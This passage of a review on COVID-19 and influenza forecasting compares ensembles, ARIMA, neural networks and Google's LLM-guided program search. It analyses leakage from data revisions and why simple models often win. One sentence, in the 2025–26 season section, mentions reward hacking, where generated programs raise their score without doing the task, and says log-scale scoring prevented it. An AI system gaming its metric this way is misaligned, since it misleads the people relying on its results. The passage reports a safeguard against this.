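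Funk (2026) analysed forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub and found that adding models made ensembles more accurate and more stable. Choosing only models with better past scores brought no particular advantage, which agrees with the US result for cases. Funk therefore advises organisers to recruit a moderate number of teams before trying to improve individual models.

More surprisingly, Funk found no clear benefit from diversity among the models. In the formula, models whose errors differ have a lower $\rho$ and should combine better. This may be because models of different types still share many errors, since they are fitted to the same reported counts and may all fail to predict the same change in behaviour or testing. If so, adding a neural network to a group of compartmental models would help mainly by increasing the number of models.

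### Google's program-writing system

The newest approach automates the work of the modelling team. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which uses a large language model, an AI system that generates text and computer code, to write forecasting programs. These programs predict the number of patients, rather than the language model itself.

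ERA starts with a description of the task and a first program. A language model rewrites the program, and ERA runs the new version on past data and scores it. ERA then chooses the next program to rewrite from all those so far. It favours programs with good scores but gives a bonus to those it has rarely rewritten, so it can return to an earlier idea when the current one stops improving. For COVID-19, each search produced about 2,000 programs.

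After the 2024/25 season's data had come in, Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on weekly hospital admissions from that season for 52 US states and territories. The forecasts covered the current week and the next three. For each forecast date, ERA selected a program by its WIS over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, against 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble.

In a second experiment, the team gave ERA specific ideas to work from. ERA first rebuilt eight models that other teams had submitted to the hub, using only the models' short public descriptions. Six rebuilt versions scored better than the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used.

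ERA then combined these models in pairs, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both of their component models. Including those based on ideas from two other Google AI tools, 14 programs beat the hub's ensemble. Some could have done so by luck, because the test compared dozens of programs on only three forecast dates, in consecutive weeks of April 2025.

ERA's successful programs were mostly built from familiar methods. Two parent models appeared most often among the winning hybrids. One based its forecasts on historical averages for the time of year. The other was an autoregression on the last six weeks, closely related to the ARIMA-type models described earlier. It took the fourth root of the counts to compress the peaks and used the same coefficients for every state. Other hybrids added decision trees or a model that estimates the reproduction number. ERA's results therefore support automated search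 and combining methods, but provide little evidence on whether an LSTM or a transformer forecasts better.

### Data revisions

Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that they used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. The hub's teams had to use the figures available each week, which hospitals and health authorities often corrected later.

A forecasting method can look more accurate when tested on corrected data than it would have been in real time. Suppose a state first reports 60 admissions for last week and later corrects the figure to 100, and this week's true count is also 100. A persistence forecast, which repeats last week's figure, would be 60 if made at the time, an error of 40. The same method applied a year later to the corrected data would give 100, with no error.

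Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed ERA's forecasts in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* to measure the effect, using files that the Google team shared. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count available at the time was later revised. In the table, a relative WIS below 1 means that Google's forecasts beat the hub's ensemble.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
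|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the data barely changed, but ERA appeared 31% better where the latest count changed by more than a quarter. Grouping by the absolute size of the change gave similar results, with a relative WIS of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25.

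Much of ERA's total advantage came from a few extreme cases. The nine forecasts with the largest absolute revisions, of 1,430 in all, accounted for 20% of it. A single date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28%; it fell in the holiday period, when reports are especially prone to later correction.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of the 11% improvement. The evidence for a large effect is strong, but the estimate is indirect. States with large revisions may differ from the others in ways that also affect accuracy, and ERA kept an 8% lead where the latest count had changed by only 1–5%. Rerunning ERA with the figures available each week would measure the effect directly. Bracher and Funk still find it impressive that the system matched the ensemble.

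Revisions distort this comparison so badly because only one side had the corrected data. They matter less when every team works from the same preliminary figures. In the US case evaluation, 17% of the weekly state counts later changed, but leaving those weeks out barely changed the results.

The retrospective studies in earlier sections usually gave all their models the same corrected series. Corrected data can make every model look more accurate than it would have been at the time, and may also favour methods that rely heavily on the latest count, such as persistence.

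### The 2025–26 season

Google's next test avoided the problem because the team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised system that the team entered in the CDC's hubs for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 season. The revised system combined several programs into an ensemble instead of choosing one.

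Martinson and colleagues report that the system consistently matched or beat the hubs' ensembles, and Bracher and Funk note that it ranked first on the leader boards for all three diseases. It also handled RSV, for which it had little past training data.

The 2025–26 result is compatible with the reanalysis of 2024–25, because Google had changed the method and a model's relative performance can vary a good deal from season to season. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better programs and how much from combining them, since ensembles had done well before a language model wrote any of their components.

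Martinson and colleagues also ran retrospective experiments on how to guide the search. Scoring programs on a log scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the task as intended. An automated judge checked that each program implemented the epidemiological theory it was supposed to.

For influenza alone, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compares 39 models that forecast weekly hospital admissions from November 2025 to May 2026, which the CDC classed as statistical, mechanistic, artificial intelligence or machine learning, or ensemble. The CDC's own ensemble ranked 7th but was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Google's system came first on the influenza leader board, according to Bracher and Funk. The CDC's ensemble again had trouble when the trend changed quickly. Its national 50% and 95% intervals missed both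 the rise in admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January.

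## Why simpler models sometimes win

Most case models in the US Forecast Hub were less accurate than persistence, which repeats the last count, and in Malaysia an LSTM was less accurate than ARIMA. In principle, a neural network should never forecast worse than persistence, because it can learn to copy the last count. Several mechanisms can make it do worse in practice, and they call for different remedies, since more data reduces only some sources of error.

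### Estimation error

Every coefficient that a forecaster estimates from noisy data is slightly wrong, and these mistakes add to the forecast error. Suppose a linear regression has the right form, and the forecaster fits its $k$ coefficients to $n$ observations by least squares. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error for new outcomes at the same inputs is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

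The 1 stands for the noise in the new outcomes, which no model can remove. The $k/n$ is the average variance of the fitted values, as a share of $\sigma^2$.

Estimating three coefficients from 200 days of data adds 1.5% to the squared error, while estimating 50 adds 25%. The larger model can still forecast more accurately if it captures a pattern that the smaller one misses, but only if leaving out that pattern raises the smaller model's squared error by more than 23% (1.25 / 1.015 = 1.23).

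The formula understates the forecast error of large models, because forecasts involve new inputs as well as new outcomes. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the share added to the error is $k/(n-k-1)$, or 34% for 50 coefficients. The overlap between neighbouring days raises this share further.

The formula does not apply to an LSTM. Entering the 4,352 weights of a small LSTM layer would give a squared error almost 23 times the noise variance, but least squares has no unique solution when $k$ exceeds $n$, and dropout and early stopping keep the weights from moving freely. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, shows the effect of such limits. If the penalty halves all 50 coefficients, the error from estimating them falls from 25% to about 6% of the noise variance, but the model understates every real effect by half. There is no equally simple calculation for an LSTM.

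A very large network can come close to a small statistical model. *Improving Neural Networks for Time-Series Forecasting using Data Augmentation and AutoML* (Javeri, Toutiaee and colleagues, 2021) forecasts daily US deaths from a 376-day series, using the first 60% for training. The network had two layers of 1,024 units and about 1.1 million weights, or nearly 5,000 per training day. Over horizons of 1 to 14 days, the network's symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) averaged 22.2%, against 21.5% for SARIMA. The comparison favored SARIMA, because Javeri and colleagues refitted it every five days but trained the network only once, and they picked SARIMA's order for each horizon by its test error.

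Comparing series of different lengths gives mixed support to the estimation-error explanation. Rana, in *Statistical Transformations and Normalization Strategies in Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), tested 16 models on weekly US data. The table gives the average sMAPE for SARIMA, for PatchTST (a transformer that reads a series in segments) and for an encoder-decoder LSTM with attention:

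| Series | Weeks of data | SARIMA | PatchTST | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness | About 925 | 32.6% | 29.1% | 46.4% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus | 519 | 30.3% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 116 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 19.5% |

The transformer beat SARIMA on the longest series and lost to it on the shortest, as the estimation-error explanation predicts. But the LSTM did best on the shortest series, where the same explanation predicts it should do worst. The diseases and horizons also differ, and Rana had no separate validation period for COVID-19, so the tuning may have favoured the networks there.

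### Changing conditions

More history reduces estimation error only if the past still resembles the present. Suppose a model predicts deaths as a fixed share of earlier cases. For 180 days, 2% of people with confirmed cases die, and then vaccination cuts the share to 1% for the latest 20 days. An average over all 200 days gives 1.9%, so with 1,000 cases a day the model forecasts 19 deaths a day instead of 10.

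An average over the latest 20 days gives the right share but is noisier than a 200-day average. If each day's share varies by 0.4 percentage points, the standard error is 0.09 points for the 20-day average and 0.03 for the 200-day one. The 20-day average is still more accurate here because the change in the share is much larger than the noise, though the 200-day average would be more accurate after a small change.

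Mechanistic models also lose accuracy when conditions change. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* describes a compartmental model fitted to deaths in spring 2020. Its forecasts improved until mid-May as data accumulated, then got worse as conditions changed. By 3 June, the model gave too high a probability that the epidemic would die out, and it no longer matched even the rise in cases that had already happened.

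The obvious remedy for outdated training data is to keep retraining the model. *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Adaptive Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases* (Stylianides, Malialis and Kolios, 2023) tested this on daily cases in Cyprus from October 2020 to October 2022. A simple network updated every day had a mean absolute error of 186 cases for one-day forecasts, 342 for seven-day forecasts and 524 for 14-day forecasts. The same kind of network, trained only once on one month of data, had errors of 768, 599 and 687. Because the second network's training data was very limited as well as old, the comparison exaggerates the harm from old data alone.

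Stylianides and colleagues also varied the network's memory, which is the number of past examples reused in each update. For 14-day forecasts from raw counts, raising it from 1 to 360 cut the MAE from 524 to 419 cases. For seven-day forecasts from 20 summary features, including vaccination and school closures, raising it from 1 to 30 increased the MAE from 285 to 514, possibly because the link between restrictions and cases changed more from variant to variant than the link between last week's cases and next week's. Stylianides and colleagues call the role of memory unclear.

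Rana's newer test of retraining also gave mixed results. Each week, Rana added the latest week of COVID-19 data to the training set, dropped the oldest and retrained the models. The average error fell for 10 of the 14 models trained by machine-learning methods. A plain feed-forward network improved the most, from 38.1% to 27.0%. SARIMA's error rose from 23.6% to 27.9%, but Rana had also changed the model's orders, so retraining may not be the cause.

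Updating a model's weights may also be too slow. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on data up to May 2021 to predict, using five categories, whether weekly COVID-19 hospitalisations in each US state would rise or fall, then tested it week by week until December 2022. Without updates, its accuracy dropped from 71% in the BA.1 variant period to 43% in the BA.5 period. Its accuracy over the whole test was 56.1%, and further training on each week's outcomes raised this only to 56.6%.

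EpiEvolve keeps the model's weights fixed and stores past forecasts with their outcomes. When it looks for similar cases, it halves the similarity score of any case from an earlier phase of the epidemic. It also turns repeated errors into written rules. This raised accuracy to 62.9% and cut the time to recover after a new variant from five weeks to two. These results are for forecasts of categories rather than counts, and Lu and colleagues' main comparison does not include persistence or ARIMA.

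Forecasters can get data that are both plentiful and recent by pooling many places. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* describes an autoregression trained on the latest 21 days of data from 306 US hospital regions, which gives 6,426 examples. Each forecast uses an intercept and three coefficients, for the current case rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. By the formula above, estimating these four numbers adds only 0.06% to the squared error. The true figure is higher because regions share waves, but it should still be small. Penalizing the coefficients did not generally improve the forecasts, which suggests that the model had little estimation error left to remove. This small model was competitive with many of the best case forecasts in the US Hub.

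### Slow change and noisy reports

Over a few days, the underlying level of an epidemic usually changes less than the reported counts fluctuate. Suppose the level is 1,000 cases and rises by 20 a day, while the reported counts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 100. A forecaster who knew every future level exactly would still have an RMSE of 100 because of this scatter. Persistence, which uses the latest reported count as the forecast, has an RMSE of 143 one day ahead, 199 at seven days and 578 at 28 days.

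A perfect model could therefore reduce the RMSE of a persistence forecast by only 43 cases at one day, but by 478 at 28 days. Forecasting the average of the last seven counts achieves part of the one-day gain without any knowledge of the epidemic. It lowers the RMSE to 134 because averaging reduces the noise in the forecast. A more complex model can then reduce the RMSE by at most another 34 cases, and its estimation error can easily cancel that gain.

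This explanation fits weekly totals and averages better than raw counts, where the weekday cycle makes neighbouring days very different. Javeri and colleagues' errors for daily US deaths show the cycle clearly:

| Days ahead | Persistence | SARIMA | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| 7 | 17.4% | 19.4% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 47.8% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| 14 | 24.1% | 25.4% | 26.0% |

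The persistence model, which uses the last daily count as its forecast, did well only when the target day fell on the same weekday as that count. When forecasting seven days ahead, it beat every other model in the study.

Some noise would remain even if authorities reported every case on time. If deaths occur independently and a county expects four a day, the daily number has a standard deviation of two, or 50% of the expected number. For 10,000 expected cases, the standard deviation is 100, or 1%. This may be one reason the Hub's case forecasts were less skilful for smaller areas.

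Chance also affects who infects whom. *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic* (2012) explains that even a forecaster who knew the exact transmission parameters could not predict an epidemic's course exactly. The uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon until forecasts are no longer useful. How far ahead that happens depends on the epidemic and the precision required.

Scarpino and Petri (2017), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, looked for limits to how predictable outbreaks are without assuming a particular model. They used permutation entropy, which measures how evenly the possible orderings of neighbouring values occur. Case counts from three successive weeks, for example, can be ordered in six ways. If all six are equally common, the measure is at its maximum and the ordering of past weeks doesn't help with forecasting. If cases always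 rise, only one ordering occurs and the measure is zero. They found that how far ahead forecasts are useful varies by disease, but left open whether forecasts fail because of poor data and gaps in knowledge or because of a fundamental limit.

### What past counts leave out

Retraining helps only after a change appears in the data, and at first the counts may contain almost no sign of it. Suppose a state has 990 daily cases from an old variant, which is shrinking by 0.03 a day on the log scale, and 10 from a new variant, which is growing by 0.10 a day.

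| Day | Old variant | New variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 650 | 41 | 691 |
| 28 | 427 | 164 | 592 |
| 42 | 281 | 667 | 948 |

Total daily cases fall for the first 26 days. A forecaster who extends the decline of the first two weeks expects about 330 cases on day 42, roughly a third of the true number. A larger network trained on the same totals has little more information to use, since the only sign of the later rise is that the decline is slowing slightly. But genetic sequencing would show a new variant's share rising from 1% to 6% by day 14.

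Lockdowns create a similar ambiguity. In the model that Castro and colleagues fitted to Spain, susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$. After $t$ days, the reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R}(t)=\mathcal{R}_0\,\frac{p+q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}{p+q}$$

If $\mathcal{R}_0=4$, a lockdown with $p=0.02$ and $q=0.08$ eventually lowers the reproduction number to 0.8, and the epidemic shrinks. With $p=0.03$ and $q=0.07$, the reproduction number settles at 1.2 and the epidemic keeps growing. But after one week the two values are still close, at 2.4 and 2.6. Growth is slowing in both cases, so a bend in the curve does not show that a peak is coming.

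It is also hard to predict when a wave will end. Even with three weeks of data from after Spain's peak, Castro and colleagues' estimates of when confirmed active cases would drop below 1,000 spanned about three months. Adding data did not always narrow the range.

If missing information causes the largest errors, different models should make them at the same time. This happened in Austria, where three research groups produced a joint forecast. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* reports that large misses typically occurred in all the models at once, and sometimes marked a real change in the epidemic. This evidence is only suggestive, because shared faults in the data could also cause shared misses. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, also attribute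 lower accuracy to policy changes.

Forecasters can sometimes use outside knowledge to predict a turning point. In early 2021, two teams whose models simulated individual people correctly forecast a downturn in Polish cases, drawing heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* calls this a rather rare exception. Both models were far more complex than an autoregression, so simplicity is no advantage when a forecaster has relevant knowledge that a simple model cannot use.

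### When complex models gain

The best evidence for complexity comes from influenza. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flusion*, describe the model that ranked first in the CDC's 2023–24 forecasting challenge for weekly hospital admissions. Its main component is gradient boosting, the decision-tree method that XGBoost uses. The national admissions data covered only one typical season, so the team added older records of outpatient visits and of admissions at selected hospitals. They then removed parts of the training data to see what mattered:

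| Model | Training data | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | All places, all three sources | 30.3 |
| Gradient boosting | One place at a time, all three sources | 37.8 |
| Linear autoregression | All places, admissions only | 39.5 |
| Gradient boosting | All places, admissions only | 41.5 |
| Flat baseline | Past admissions | 48.5 |

The simple autoregression beat gradient boosting when both used only admissions data. With all three sources, gradient boosting had a 23% lower error than the autoregression, which Ray and colleagues trained only on admissions data. The complex model won only once it had enough related data, as the estimation-error explanation predicts. The test covers one season of a familiar disease and a tree-based model. In the first year of a new pandemic, there are no older records of the same disease.

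Leading indicators have helped less than one might hope. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* added five indicators to an autoregression, one at a time, including insurance claims, a symptom survey and Google searches for loss of smell or taste. Each improved accuracy overall, and replacing them with random noise brought essentially no gain, so the indicators contained real information. But most of the benefit came when cases were flat or falling, and only the Google searches improved the average forecast while cases were rising.

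Even case counts can be a weak indicator of future hospitalisations. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found no model in which recent cases consistently improved forecasts of hospitalisations in California and Massachusetts. Trends in cases ran only marginally ahead of trends in hospitalisations.

Wastewater could reveal infections before people take a test. Fazli and Shakeri (2022), in *Leveraging Wastewater Monitoring for COVID-19 Forecasting in the US*, trained a transformer on 11 counties to forecast cases per 100,000 people for ten days. Adding wastewater virus measurements cut the MAE from 17.9 to 16.0. In two counties left out of training, adding them raised the MAE from 9.9 to 10.7 but lowered the sMAPE from 36.5% to 32.9%.

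Fazli and Shakeri's reported errors are probably lower than their model would produce in real use. They filled the days between weekly wastewater readings by interpolation, which uses the next reading before a forecaster would have it. They also assumed that the forecaster knew government restrictions ten days ahead. Their test did not include a simple model for comparison, so it cannot show that wastewater data require a transformer.

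Nonlinear relations are a sound theoretical reason to use a network, but there is little direct evidence of a benefit. In Cyprus, Stylianides and colleagues' network had a 14-day MAE of 1,209 cases in the large wave of winter 2021–22, compared with 1,434 for ARIMA. ARIMA was more accurate in the other four waves. The ARIMA model was a basic version with one autoregressive term and no differencing, so its forecasts drift back towards an average when cases surge. The network's advantage in the large wave may come from this ARIMA specification rather than from nonlinearity.

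### Failures of implementation

Complex models lose some reported comparisons because of how researchers built them. For example, the LSTM in Panja and colleagues' benchmark apparently received unscaled counts. Tuning settings, including input length, cut the errors of Rana's transformers on influenza-like illness by up to 12%. In *The EpiBench Platform to Propel AI/ML-based Epidemic Forecasting* (2021), the choice of smoothing method strongly affected forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, and combining versions of the same model with different smoothing and settings improved them significantly.

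Simple models can also fail when they are poorly set up. On influenza-like illness, Rana's SARIMA had an average error of 32.6% with a log transformation and differencing, 45.1% with differencing alone and 59.5% with neither. Depending on these two steps, SARIMA either beat most of the networks or lost to all of them. When a paper reports that a network beat ARIMA by a wide margin, the network may therefore have been set up more carefully than the ARIMA model.

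Better training can also look more effective than it is. Javeri and colleagues doubled the length of their series by inserting half-day values, each the average of one day's true count and SARIMA's forecast for the next day. This cut their network's average error from 22.2% to 20.0%, below SARIMA's 21.5%. But the forecasts for the first half of the series came from a SARIMA model fitted to the whole series, including the test period. Information from the test period could therefore leak into the training data. It would do so only through a few coefficients, so the effect may be small, but it favours the network.

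In Rana's strongest COVID-19 result, a retrained LSTM with attention predicted weekly US deaths one to four weeks ahead with an error of 12.9%, compared with 14.1% for the best Hub model Rana considered. This comparison has a similar weakness, because Rana worked afterwards with a finished series, while the Hub team had to forecast in real time.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time and keeping the forecast dates the same:

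| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Train on 1, 10, 100 and 300 regions over the same dates | The network gains on the autoregression as regions are added |
| Changing conditions | Keep the number of examples fixed but make them older | Errors rise with the age of the examples |
| Noise | Use simulated epidemics and add more reporting noise | All models approach the same error |
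| Missing information | Reveal a coming policy change or the new variant's share | Errors fall mainly at turning points |
| Poor implementation | Give several teams the same data and equal time for tuning | The ranking changes although the data do not |

The test should include persistence, a pooled autoregression, SARIMA, an SEIR model with changing transmission, an LSTM and a pretrained model. It should also include hybrids that build epidemic equations into a network, which Panja and colleagues say are missing from their own benchmark. The noise test needs simulated epidemics because nobody knows the true noise level in real counts.

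For the real epidemics, every model should receive the figures as they stood on each forecast date. The models in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* looked up to 10% more accurate with corrected figures, and their ranking changed. Ray and colleagues' removal tests on influenza come close to what the first row of the table describes. Repeating them with daily COVID-19 counts and an LSTM would show how much of the networks' disadvantage comes from a shortage of data.
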